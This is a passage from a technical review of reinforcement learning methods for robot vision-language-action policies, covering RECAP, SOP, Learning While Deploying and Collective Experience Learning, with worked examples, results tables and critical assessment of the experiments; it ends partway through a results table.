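C is a constant large enough to give every failed episode a low return. Rewards are not discounted, so the return from any moment of a successful episode is minus the number of steps left. A policy maximises its return by succeeding quickly.

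The value function predicts this return from the camera images and the instruction. It has the same design as the VLA but uses a smaller vision-language model, with 670 million parameters. Like DeepMind's critic, it is distributional: it predicts a probability for each of 201 ranges of return, or bins, and the value is the average weighted by those probabilities. Because some tasks take much longer than others, the team rescales each task's returns to lie between −1 and 0. If a task's longest episode lasts 200 seconds, or 10,000 steps at 50 steps a second, each bin covers about 50 steps. The value can still change by less than one bin because it is an average.

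For each recorded moment, training raises the probability that the value function assigns to the bin containing the episode's actual return from then on. Unlike DeepMind's critic, RECAP's value function only scores situations that a robot has been in, so it largely avoids extrapolation error. The drawback is that its predictions reflect the average behaviour in the dataset, which mixes demonstrators, old policies and new ones. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function trained by temporal-difference learning could do better in principle, but they found the simpler method very reliable.

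The advantage of an action compares the forecast at that moment with the forecast 50 steps, or one second, later:

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value is −120 now and −60 after 50 steps. The advantage is −50 + (−60) − (−120) = +10. The robot spent 50 steps and got 60 steps closer to finishing, so it is 10 steps ahead of the forecast. If it had fumbled and the value after 50 steps were −200, the advantage would be −50 + (−200) − (−120) = −130.

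An action is marked positive only if its advantage exceeds the task's threshold, so the +10 in the example could be positive on one task and negative on another. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from each round's rollouts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, only about 10% did. Training on good demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy for that task, and a stricter threshold favours the fastest actions.

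In pretraining, about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive. The team used a cruder calculation, subtracting the predicted value from the actual return over the rest of the episode. This needs only one prediction per example, but the result is affected by any good or bad luck later in the episode.

Scoring the same episodes that the value function learned from carries a risk. Suppose it memorises a successful episode and predicts exactly how many steps are left at each moment. With n steps left, the advantage is

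−50 − (n − 50) + n = 0

for good and bad actions alike, and the marks no longer carry any information. Amin and colleagues tried to prevent this by also training the value function on a small amount of web data. *SimPT* (2026) splits the episodes into five groups and scores each group with a value function trained on the other four, much as Konyushkova and colleagues did with two halves of their archive. Together with a filter that smooths the predictions over time, this raised RECAP's success rate in simulation from 76.5% to 79.4%. With 1,400 trials for each version, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points, so overfitting probably costs RECAP something, but not very much.

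*ALOE* (2026) also objects that, in a phone-assembly task, RECAP's advantage estimates could give credit to moments when the gripper had closed on nothing. ALOE instead trains a Q-function, which scores the action itself. This brings back the need to estimate the results of untried actions, so ALOE uses deliberately pessimistic estimates to limit the resulting errors.

### Why bad actions are useful

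The VLA receives the mark as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before it produces its actions. This is called advantage conditioning. Apart from the extra text, training is ordinary imitation.

A fumbled grasp marked negative is a correct example of a negative action in that situation, so the network can learn from it without learning to fumble. The network also learns from negative examples how cloth, cardboard and the robot's own arms behave, and it uses most of the same internal computation under both marks. On the robot, the instruction always includes "Advantage: positive".

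The earlier example of the green object in a crooked grip shows how much depends on the marks. The old policy lowers the object 75% of the time (50% success) and regrips it 25% of the time (90% success), so its overall success rate is 60%. For simplicity, the example ignores how long each action takes.

If every action in a successful episode were marked positive, lucky attempts at lowering would count as positive too. Successful lowering would make up 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 of all attempts, and successful regripping 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. When conditioned on the positive mark, the new policy would therefore regrip 0.225 / (0.375 + 0.225) = 37.5% of the time and succeed 65% of the time. Cloning only the successful episodes would give the same result.

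A good value function does better because its forecast changes with the robot's action, before luck affects the outcome. The forecast rises from 0.6 to 0.9 as soon as the robot starts to regrip, and falls to 0.5 when the robot starts to lower the object. Every regrip is then marked positive and every lowering negative, so the new policy always regrips and succeeds 90% of the time. In practice, the marks will usually fall between these two cases.

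### The formula and classifier-free guidance

Amin and colleagues write the improved policy as

π_new(a | o) ∝ π_old(a | o) × [π_old(a | positive, o) / π_old(a | o)]^β

Here o is the observation together with the instruction, a is the action, and π_old describes the behaviour in the dataset. ∝ means the probabilities must still be rescaled to sum to 1. The fraction is above 1 for actions that are more common among the positive examples than in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is proportional to the probability that the action would be marked positive.

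With β = 1, the old policy cancels out, and the formula reduces to prompting the network for a positive action. A larger β strengthens the preference for positive actions. When the marks follow the final outcome, raising β from 1 to 2 increases the share of regripping from 37.5% to 52% and success from 65% to 71%.

Image generators use the same device, called classifier-free guidance, to follow a caption more closely. The network learns to produce images both with and without captions, and the generator then pushes each image further in the direction in which the caption changes the result. For a flow-matching policy, let f be the predicted direction from noise towards an action chunk. The robot follows

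f(no mark) + β × [f(positive) − f(no mark)]

The team omits the mark from a random 30% of training examples so that the network also learns to act without one.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) established the link between guidance and reinforcement learning. It proved that the new policy is at least as good as the old one if actions with a higher advantage are more likely to receive the mark. The proof assumes true advantages and exact probabilities, so it doesn't apply when the value function is badly fitted.

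That method sets the threshold at zero and chooses β when the policy runs. Amin and colleagues found that a high β can push movements to the extremes of what the network has learned, which makes the robot overly aggressive, so they control the strength of the preference mainly through the threshold. They use β = 1 by default, which adds no computation on the robot, and raise it to between 1.5 and 2.5 where that helps.

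### How this differs from AWR and PPO

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is closely related to the CRR method in DeepMind's semi-supervised experiments. It weights each recorded action by exp(A/λ), where A is the action's advantage and λ sets how strongly the weights favour good actions. It does not add a mark to the input to show which actions are good.

In the crooked-grip example, lowering has an advantage of −0.1 and regripping has an advantage of +0.3. With λ = 0.1, the new policy regrips about 95% of the time, but about 95% of the training weight falls on a quarter of the examples. With λ = 0.3, the weights are more even, but the new policy regrips only 56% of the time. AWR therefore trades off a strong preference for good actions against making use of all the data. Advantage conditioning avoids this tradeoff by training on every example at full weight.

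Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the probability of an action directly. It increases

[π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)] × A

while keeping the ratio close to 1. A negative advantage makes the action less likely, so PPO can learn from failures too. It has two problems here. It needs the probability of an action, which a flow-matching network does not readily provide, and it works best with a steady supply of fresh episodes from the current policy. Amin and colleagues approximated the probability from the network's training loss. Because their episodes were already stored, they also had to keep each change to the policy very small for training to remain stable.

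The team compared RECAP, AWR and PPO on T-shirts and shorts, using the same robot data. RECAP had by far the highest throughput. PPO performed poorly. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy. Neither PPO nor AWR clearly improved on the policy that had collected the first round's data.

The comparison favours AWR and PPO in one respect, since some of their training episodes came from policies that RECAP had already improved. But both started from the ordinary π0.6 model, whereas RECAP started from a version pretrained with advantage marks, so some of RECAP's lead may come from this difference in pretraining.

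*Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a robot laundry competition, combines AWR's weights with RECAP's marks. The weights reduce the influence of bad actions mistakenly marked as positive. According to the paper, the combination helps a policy fold cleanly at the first attempt but does little to teach it to rescue a garment it has already ruined.

### What the practice achieved

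Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a pair of stationary arms with two-fingered grippers and three cameras. Most of the tasks involved soft or irregular materials, and they ran the box assembly task in a working factory.

| Task and time limit | Rollouts without help | Episodes with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50% |
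| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt, 500 s | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled |
| Double espresso, 200 s | 414 in one round | 429 | Throughput more than doubled |
| Box assembly, 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Throughput fell, then doubled |
| T-shirt with the collar up, 200 s | 600 in each of two rounds | Unclear | 97% success |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robots practiced little compared with MT-Opt's 800,000 episodes. If no episode ran past the time limit, the two rounds with T-shirts and shorts took at most 33 robot-hours, or a little over eight hours on four robots, and the two rounds of box assembly took at most 320 robot-hours. These totals exclude the demonstrations, and a policy without such extensive pretraining would presumably need much more practice.

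For T-shirts and shorts, the first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. The policy was nearly as fast as the expert demonstrator, so operators found it hard to take over usefully and did not correct it. The 50% gain is therefore good evidence that a VLA can improve from labelled practice alone.

Box assembly improved less smoothly. The success rate rose in both rounds, but throughput fell after the first, so the robot must have taken longer on each attempt. One possible reason is that the policy copies corrections as positive actions even when they are slow, although the team did not test this. Throughput doubled from that lower level in the second round, so the gain over the original policy may be less than twofold. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within the time limit in about 90% of attempts but still had trouble placing them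 on the stack.

The collar test measured whether practice could remove one fault. Each episode began with the same orange T-shirt lying flat in a position from which the starting policy often folded it wrongly. To succeed, the robot had to leave the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 episodes, it did so 97% of the time.

Amin and colleagues say this policy learned without any corrections, but an appendix to their 2025 paper lists 658 correction episodes and about 1,000 unaided episodes for the same experiment. If training included those corrections, the test still shows that RECAP can remove a fault with fairly little data, but not that it can do so without corrections. The task was also unusually narrow, with one shirt and one starting position.

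The 2026 version adds a test of a policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections. This policy did worse than the full method on the T-shirts and shorts task. It is unclear which corrections it used, since the team had collected none in the practice rounds for that task. Across tasks, Amin and colleagues generally got the best results by combining corrections with unaided rollouts.

Physical Intelligence also filmed long runs in which its robots made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and assembled 59 boxes that a factory used to pack chocolates. These runs show that the policies can keep working for hours, but the measured success rates are better evidence of reliability. Those rates, however, come from the settings in which the robots had practised.

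### Why each round starts from the pretrained model

After each round, the team restarts from the pretrained VLA and value function and trains them on all the task's episodes, so the robot's earlier experience isn't lost. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds, although they think continuing from the latest model might also work.

Drift can come from errors in the value function's labels. If the first value function wrongly favours a clumsy way of folding a sleeve, the first policy learns it. The next value function may correct the labels, but a policy that continued training from the previous round would still have the habit. Restarting the policy avoids this because it then learns only from the corrected labels.

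The meaning of "positive" also changes between rounds. As the robot gets faster, the forecast improves and the team resets the threshold, so an action that was better than usual in the first round may be ordinary in the second. Because training starts again each round, the policy never has to unlearn the old standard.

Restarting means repeating computation every round, and it isn't always necessary. Lampe and colleagues, for example, improved their best stacking policy by continuing to train it in the second round.

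### What still depends on people

RECAP requires people to label every episode, reset the scene and, on most tasks, stand ready to take over. Unlike DeepMind's annotators, they don't have to judge individual moments, but the number of labels still grows with the number of attempts.

The method also does little to search for new solutions. It relies on random variation in the policy's actions and on what the operators demonstrate. Marking a rare good action can make it more common, but if neither the policy nor an operator has tried a better way to fold a shirt, the dataset contains no positive example of it. This matters less when the starting policy is competent, which is one reason the team begins with demonstrations.

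RECAP labels corrections as positive even when the value function would score them poorly. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act well and that taking over can disrupt the task. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and rely on unaided rollouts to refine speed and movement. HIL-SERL is better protected against poor corrections because its critic also evaluates the operator's actions.

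Amin and colleagues did not systematically test other thresholds, numbers of bins or ways of treating corrections, so it is hard to say how sensitive the results are to these choices. Other groups have had to work from the published description. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used an open-source reproduction because official code and model weights were not available when it was submitted. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) compares its method with an adapted version of RECAP that runs for only one round.

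### Physical Intelligence's later work

RECAP trains a separate specialist for each task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, Physical Intelligence combined the specialists' experience in a single general model. The model's training data includes the episodes that the specialists produced during practice, along with failures, weaker demonstrations and videos of people. RLDG had also used specialists to teach a general model, but it kept only their successful episodes.

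The new model's instruction can instead include the episode's length in steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that stretch of the recording. The length comes from the recording, and people supply the score and mark the mistakes. When the model runs on the robot, the instruction specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a length shorter than that of about 85% of the recorded episodes. The team can strengthen the instruction's effect with classifier-free guidance, as in RECAP.

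Without further training for the individual tasks, π0.7 matched the success rates of the RECAP specialists on T-shirts and shorts, varied laundry, espresso and boxes, and had higher throughput on varied laundry and boxes. The accompanying announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), attributes this to "distilling experience generated during Recap training" into the new model with these labels.

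Ai and colleagues tested that explanation by training one version without episodes from earlier policies and another without the speed, quality and mistake labels. Both did worse on all four tasks, especially in throughput. So the stored experience helped, and the model needed the labels to use it well. But the first version's training data excluded every recording of a policy running on its own during evaluation, including policies that RECAP had not trained, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RECAP.

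The results also leave open whether a general model needs its own value function. Human quality scores and recorded speeds were enough for the model to match the specialists, but some of the best episodes existed only because RECAP had already trained those specialists.

Physical Intelligence has also moved towards online training. *RL Token* (2026) takes a compact internal signal from a VLA and uses it for fast reinforcement learning while the robot practises. The company says that, with a few hours of data, this improves throughput on precise tasks.

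Commercial use of Physical Intelligence's models has also grown, but so far it provides little evidence about RECAP. In February 2026, the company published results from partner companies, including a robot from Ultra that packed customer orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. That robot ran π0.6, the model without advantage marks. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a test version of a service that lets other developers upload their own data, fine-tune the company's latest models and run them on their robots.

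## Learning While Deploying: sixteen robots updating one policy

RECAP's robots collect episodes with one version of the policy until a new one has been trained. In January 2026, AgiBot described SOP (Scalable Online Post-training), a system that trains one VLA on a central server while a fleet keeps working and sends the robots new versions between episodes. Learning While Deploying (LWD) followed at the end of April. It used sixteen robots and a reinforcement learning method built for this stream of data. After the fleet had practiced for four hours, a single LWD policy averaged a score of 0.95 on eight tasks, from restocking shelves to brewing tea.

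### SOP: ten robots and a central learner

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used ten two-armed robots, of which four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. Each robot uploads its recording at the end of every episode. The central learner trains the shared VLA on a mix of new episodes and older demonstrations, and publishes a new version every 25 training steps. Robots switch versions only between episodes, so each recording comes from a single version of the policy.

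Every task gets an equal share of the training data. Within a task, the learner sets the share of new episodes between 20% and 80%, and raises it when the network predicts actions less accurately in the new episodes than in the old demonstrations.

SOP can run different training methods on the learner. Pan and colleagues tried HG-DAgger, which imitates human corrections, and RECAP. After three hours, the HG-DAgger version succeeded in 94% of grocery trials, 96% of laundry trials and 98% of box trials. It beat the RECAP version most clearly on groceries, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning accurate values for so many different objects. They also kept RECAP's value function fixed while the policy changed, so its predictions must have become outdated.

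Adding robots saved time but used more robot-hours. In a separate grocery test, one robot took 174 minutes (2.9 robot-hours) to reach 80% success. Four robots were 2.4 times as fast, taking 72 minutes (4.8 robot-hours). After three hours, the four robots had reached 92.5% success and the single robot 80.5%.

### Three hours of practice against 80 hours of demonstrations

AgiBot's web page *SOP* (2026) says that three hours of the policy's own experience improved performance by approximately 30%, while 80 more hours of human data added only 4%. In the paper, both comparisons start from a model trained on 80 hours of data. Another 80 hours raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, a gain of 3.6 percentage points, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%, a gain of 22.9 points. The web page's 4% is therefore correct in percentage points, but the comparable figure for the policy's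 own experience is 23, not 30. The 30 may come from the model trained on all 160 hours, which seems to have improved from about 61% to 92.5% with four robots.

A gain of 23 points is still far larger than 3.6, but the hours aren't comparable. The three hours are clock time for a whole fleet, so four robots would have spent up to 12 robot-hours and ten robots up to 30. The learner was also running HG-DAgger by default, so people were watching the robots and correcting them. The result suggests that operators' time is better spent correcting the current policy's mistakes than recording more general demonstrations, but it doesn't show that robots learn more from their own experience than from people.

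The demonstrations are still needed. After three hours of SOP, the model that started with 160 hours of data reached 92.5%, compared with 80.0% for the one that started with 80 hours. If both runs used four robots, the extra demonstrations added about 4 points before practice and 12 points after it.

### The offline and online stages

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built on SOP's infrastructure but changed the training method. They started with π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, and trained it to imitate 336.6 hours of demonstrations of the eight tasks. They then trained the resulting policy further in two stages of reinforcement learning.

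The offline stage uses 652.5 hours of recordings: demonstrations, 128 hours of rollouts from older policies (39 of them failures), and 188 hours of play data. In play data, a person deliberately steers the robot into failures and unusual situations, and the system treats all of it as unsuccessful. About a third of the recordings therefore count as failures, which behavioural cloning can't use.

In the online stage, the sixteen robots run the current policy and a person takes over when necessary. The learner draws about half of each batch from the archive and half from the new episodes. Unlike RECAP, the method doesn't specially mark the person's corrections, and the critic evaluates them like any other action. In one eight-hour run, an episode typically reached the learner 41 seconds after it ended, and a new policy reached the robots 38 seconds after its release.

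The reward is 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 everywhere else. This provides very little information for the four longest tasks, which take three to five minutes. The policy outputs one-second chunks, so a four-minute episode contains about 240 chunks. Ordinary temporal-difference learning moves the reward signal back through the episode one chunk at a time. For the long tasks, the offline stage therefore moves it back ten chunks at a time. The online stage returns to one chunk because a ten-chunk stretch may mix the policy's actions with a person's, so its result wouldn't show how well either performed alone.

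Apart from such settings, both stages have the same objective. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid a common problem with changing methods between stages, where a critic trained offline is too cautious to guide the robot well once it starts trying new actions.

### Values from recorded actions only

Training a critic requires a value for the situation that follows each action. Taking the highest Q-value over all possible next actions would bring back extrapolation error. Averaging over recorded actions avoids this error, but it measures how well the robots and operators usually did, including in failures and play data.

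Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way between the two. Their method estimates how good the better recorded actions are, without ever asking the critic about an unrecorded one. It trains two networks. For a recorded action a in situation s, let u = Q(s, a) − V(s). The value network V minimises

u² × τ, if u is positive

u² × (1 − τ), if u is negative.

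With τ = 0.5 this gives the average. With τ = 0.9, the loss for an estimate that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, so V ends up near the top of the recorded Q-values. Statisticians call the result an expectile. The Q-network then learns to predict the reward plus the discounted V of the next situation.

The second network helps the method distinguish good actions from lucky outcomes. With a single network, a careless action that happened to work once would raise the value. Instead, Q first averages over the outcomes that followed similar actions, and V then gives more weight to the better actions. The method can also join the good beginning of one episode to the good ending of another, even if no single episode contains both. RECAP's value function can't do this, because it predicts the average outcome of the behaviour in its data.

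LWD keeps this scheme but replaces the single number V with a distribution. For each situation, a network predicts how the Q-values of the recorded actions are spread over 201 levels between −0.1 and 1.1. The learner then sets the target for Q to a quantile of this distribution, the level below which a chosen share τ of it lies.

### How a quantile keeps a rare success

Suppose a robot making tea is holding the pot badly. In 85 of 100 recordings of this situation it pours anyway, and the critic gives pouring a Q-value of 0.2. In the other 15 it puts the pot down and grips it again, with a Q-value of 0.9. The value of the situation then depends on how the learner sums up these 100 actions:

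| Summary of the recorded Q-values | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.31 |
| Expectile with τ = 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Quantile with τ = 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Quantile with τ = 0.52 | 0.20 |

A critic that uses the mean gives this situation a very low value, even though the archive contains a reliable way to recover, which is to regrip. The 0.9 quantile is the value of regripping. A critic that uses this quantile scores every earlier action that leads to the situation as if the robot will regrip, which is correct if the policy learns to do so.

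The rare success has to be repeatable. If pouring with a bad grip works one time in five by luck, its Q-value stays at 0.2, and choosing a higher quantile won't raise it. Wang and colleagues describe their method as preserving rare high returns, but the distribution covers only differences between actions and leaves out luck after the same action. RECAP also uses 201 bins, but its bins describe the range of outcomes.

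A high quantile is risky when the critic's estimates are poor, because the highest values may be mistakes. LWD therefore lowers τ when the distribution is spread out:

τ = τ_base − 0.3 × H,

within fixed limits. H is the entropy of the distribution, scaled so that it is 0 when all the probability sits on one level and 1 when it is spread evenly over all 201. The base is 0.6 in the offline stage and 0.9 in the online stage. In the teapot example H is only 0.08, so the online τ is 0.88 and the target stays at 0.90. If the probability were spread evenly over 50 levels, H would be 0.74 and τ would fall to 0.68.

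Entropy is an imperfect measure of uncertainty because a wide spread may mean either that the network's estimate is uncertain or that people and robots have tried many actions of different quality in that situation. LWD lowers the quantile in both cases, and in the second it loses some of the benefit of a high quantile.

The offline stage is even more cautious. Its τ averaged 0.52, which is almost the median. The regripping would not affect a median at all, and the median would be lower than the mean (last row of the table). The account of rare successes therefore applies mainly to the online stage.

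### Why a flow policy is hard to improve with a critic

Once the critic is trained, the policy has to learn from it. The critic's gradient shows how to change each number in an action chunk to raise the predicted value. DeepMind's 2019 method trained its policy directly with this gradient, which was easy because the policy produced an action in one pass through the network.

A flow policy takes several steps to produce a chunk. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026), a later variant of LWD's method, points out that the critic scores only the final action, but every step needs its own direction for improvement. Tracing the gradient back through all the steps would provide these directions, but it multiplies the gradient at each step by that step's sensitivity to small changes. Over nine steps, the gradient grows 38-fold if each step magnifies a change by 1.5, and shrinks to 0.2%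 of its original size if each step halves it. These sensitivities also depend on the network being trained, so one bad update can make the next gradient worse.

Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, review the usual ways round this. AWR and similar methods weight examples by the critic's value but discard the direction of improvement. Another approach trains a simpler policy that produces the chunk in one step, but that policy may lose the ability to represent two different good routes round an obstacle. A third applies the critic to half-finished, noisy chunks, although the critic has learned only from finished ones.

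Adjoint matching keeps both the gradient and the full flow policy. In LWD it works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the cloned policy turns noise into a chunk, and the computer stores each intermediate result.
2. The critic's gradient at the finished chunk gives a direction of improvement.
3. The computer carries that direction back through the frozen copy, one step at a time, to get a correction for each intermediate result.
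4. Training moves the new policy's prediction at each step towards the frozen copy's prediction plus the correction.

The last stage is ordinary regression, much like the original flow-matching training. The third stage still multiplies sensitivities, but they come from a fixed network, so errors in the new policy can't feed back into its own gradient.

The aim is a policy of the form

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_cloned(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

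The cloned policy keeps the new one close to human behaviour, and a smaller λ gives the critic more influence. Wang and colleagues report λ = 2. With Q-values between 0 and 1, the formula can increase the likelihood of one action relative to another by a factor of at most 1.65. In the teapot example, it would raise the share of regripping from 15% to only 20%. Small preferences may add up over 240 chunks, but this change looks modest next to the improvements the team measured, and the trained policy may have moved further from the cloned one than the formula implies.

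Li and Levine proved that their method reaches this target at its optimum, and it outperformed earlier methods on 50 simulated tasks. Their method generates the chunks with the policy being trained, whereas LWD uses the frozen copy, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to LWD.

### Eight tasks after four hours

Four of the eight test tasks involve groceries: restocking a shelf, a freezer and an open cooler, and correcting misplaced items. The other four are longer tasks, namely brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. Each online run lasted four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of data, with four robots sharing the grocery tasks and three on each long task.

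| Policy | Groceries (average) | Tea | Juice | Cocktail | Shoes | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| LWD, offline stage only | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| LWD, both stages | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

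The methods scored similarly on the grocery tasks, where all but plain cloning reached 0.95 or more. They differed more on the long tasks, where LWD averaged 0.91, compared with 0.77 for RECAP, 0.73 for HG-DAgger and 0.68 for cloning. LWD also took about 24 seconds less than cloning on average for a long task. The averages include failed attempts, counted up to a time limit, so fewer failures may explain part of the difference.

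Wang and colleagues call 0.95 an average success rate, but the term is accurate only for groceries. On the long tasks, trained evaluators scored each of five to eight steps 1 for success, 0.5 for success with a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for failure. The task's score is the average over its steps. A score of 0.91 could mean that the robot always finished the tea but sometimes needed a second try, or that it failed each step 9% of the time. If those failures were independent, the robot would complete every step in 47% of attempts at an eight-step task and 62% at a five-step task.

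Two further experiments tested the value learning. In the first, the team replaced LWD's distribution with the single expectile of implicit Q-learning:

| Value learning | Groceries: offline / online | Long tasks: offline / online |
|---|---|---|
| Single expectile | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.78 |
| Distribution with adaptive quantile | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.79 / 0.91 |

The second kept the distribution but fixed τ at 0.52, its average during offline training. The offline score over all eight tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.84, the same as the single expectile's score. So in the offline stage, the distribution had no overall advantage unless τ could change. With τ fixed, it did slightly better than the expectile on the long tasks and worse on groceries. No similar test exists for the online stage, where the distribution helped most. Kostrikov and colleagues found expectiles somewhat better than quantiles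 in their experiments, so the choice of quantile alone probably doesn't explain LWD's gain.

### How fair the comparison was

The paper doesn't give the number of trials behind these scores, so small differences between methods mean little. The 14-point lead over RECAP on long tasks is less likely to be chance, but it may be partly due to how the team rebuilt RECAP.

Wang and colleagues trained a single RECAP policy on all eight tasks with one advantage threshold, rather than a specialist and a threshold for each task. They chose the threshold so that 30% of the data counted as positive. AgiBot's own SOP experiments had used different thresholds for different tasks because episode lengths varied. A single threshold could leave some tasks with too few positive examples and others with too many.

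The methods also trained on different data. RECAP got two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each, twice LWD's new data, but not the 316 hours of old rollouts and play data from LWD's offline stage. HG-DAgger had about 60 robot-hours of new data and the demonstrations. LWD's ability to use old failures is an advantage over imitation, but RECAP can learn from failures too. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for LWD as a complete system than for its algorithm over RECAP's.

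In September 2026, AgiBot released 11,430 real-robot recordings of 14 tasks, including 1,024 successful and 1,369 failed rollouts, which gives outside groups some data for a fairer test.

The method also doesn't model safety, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The reward depends only on whether the task succeeds, so a robot that knocks over a glass but still serves the tea receives the full reward. This omission matters more for a policy that keeps changing while robots cut fruit and pour hot water than for one that engineers can test before release.

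### What the online stage added

The offline stage raised the average from 0.76 to 0.88, and the online stage raised it to 0.95, so most of the improvement over cloning came before the fleet had collected any new data. The offline policy scored slightly higher than HG-DAgger, which had about 60 hours of new data with human corrections. AgiBot's old failures and play data seem to have helped at least as much as those corrections, given a method that could learn from them.

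Online practice mattered more on the long tasks, where the offline stage added 11 points and the online stage another 12. The grocery tasks gained only two points online because there was little left to improve. This fits the way errors compound, since a changed policy has more chances during a long task to reach situations that aren't in the archive.

The difference between 0.88 and 0.95 can't be credited solely to updating the policy during collection, because the online policy also had 60 more robot-hours of data, human corrections, further training and a more optimistic τ. To isolate the effect of timing, the team would have to collect 60 hours with the offline policy, train on them afterwards with the same settings, and compare the result with 0.95. They reported no such test. SOP's results suggest that timing helps, since HG-DAgger and RECAP both did better online, but its RECAP test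 compared continuous updates with only two offline rounds.

New data alone did not produce LWD's full gain on the long tasks. The version with a single expectile had the same online stage but gained only six points, half as much as the full method.

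## Collective Experience Learning: ninety-six robots without new expert actions

LWD relies on a critic and on people who take over when a robot goes wrong. In October 2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience* described Collective Experience Learning (CEL), which uses neither during practice. While the robots practise, people only mark each episode as a success or failure and reset the scene. The policy imitates the successful episodes, and the failed ones determine which parts of the successes it trains on most often. With 96 robots, CEL raised the success rate at packing a phone box from 79.2% to 98.3%.

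### The starting policy

The team, from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, used two-armed AgiBot robots and π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence. Its five tasks were arranging flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, screwing a stool together and packing a phone box. Packing the box takes two to three minutes. The robot has to put the phone, case, manual, cable and charger in their places in a fixed order and close the lid. It fails if it makes no progress for eight seconds.

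Experts did a lot of work before CEL began. Policies cloned from demonstrations averaged 36.3% over the five tasks. HG-DAgger, in which operators corrected robots across the fleet, raised the average to 81.0%. CEL started from these policies but did not reuse the demonstrations or corrections.

### From a failure to similar successes

CEL assumes that a failed episode went wrong shortly before its end, and looks for successes that passed through a similar situation:

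1. It takes up to three seconds of the failed episode, ending a third of a second before the episode does. The gap leaves out frames in which the task was already lost.
2. It describes each frame by the joint positions and by image features from a frozen copy of the policy's vision network, scaled so that neither dominates.
3. It finds the most similar stretch in each stored success, keeps the ten best matches and adds a second on either side of each.
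4. It raises the chance of drawing those stretches for training, which is otherwise ordinary imitation. The policy never imitates the failed actions.

Two robots may make the same movement at different speeds, so the search uses dynamic time warping, which can stretch one recording to fit another. Each frame of the failure must match a frame of the success, and each match must be one or two frames later than the previous one. If d(i, j) is the difference between frame i of the failure and frame j of the success, the lowest total difference for a match ending there is

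D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[D(i − 1, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 2)].

For example, suppose a single number describes each frame, the plug's distance from the socket in centimetres. In the last three frames before a failure it was 6, 4 and 2. In a successful episode it was 9, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0. The first row below holds the plain differences, and the formula fills in the rest:

| Failure \ success | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
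|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | – | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | – | – | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The lowest total in the bottom row is 0. Tracing it back gives matches at frames 6, 4 and 2, which are two frames apart, so the successful robot made the same approach at half the speed. CEL divides the total by the number of matched frames and ranks the successes by the result.

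The rule allows the success to be slower than the failure but not faster, so a robot that fails because it hesitates may be hard to match with one that succeeds by going straight in.

The sampling priority w of each action chunk then changes to

w_new = 0.88 × w_old + (share of the chunk inside a retrieved stretch).

New chunks start with a priority of 0.5. After one retrieval, a chunk entirely inside the retrieved stretch has a priority of 1.44 and a chunk outside it has 0.44, so training samples the first about 3.3 times as often as the second. A retrieval loses half its weight after about five more retrievals, which keeps the emphasis on recent failures.

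The team also analysed a simplified task in which each stage succeeds or fails independently and has its own adjustable parameter. In this task, the benefit of training on one more successful example grows with the square of the stage's failure rate. An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time helps 16 times as much as one from a stage that fails 5% of the time. A real network shares its parameters between stages, so the result is only a rough guide.

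### What larger fleets achieved

The team tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had collected none of its training data. The table gives the percentage of successes by the number of robots that practised.

| Task | Start | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
| T-shirt | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
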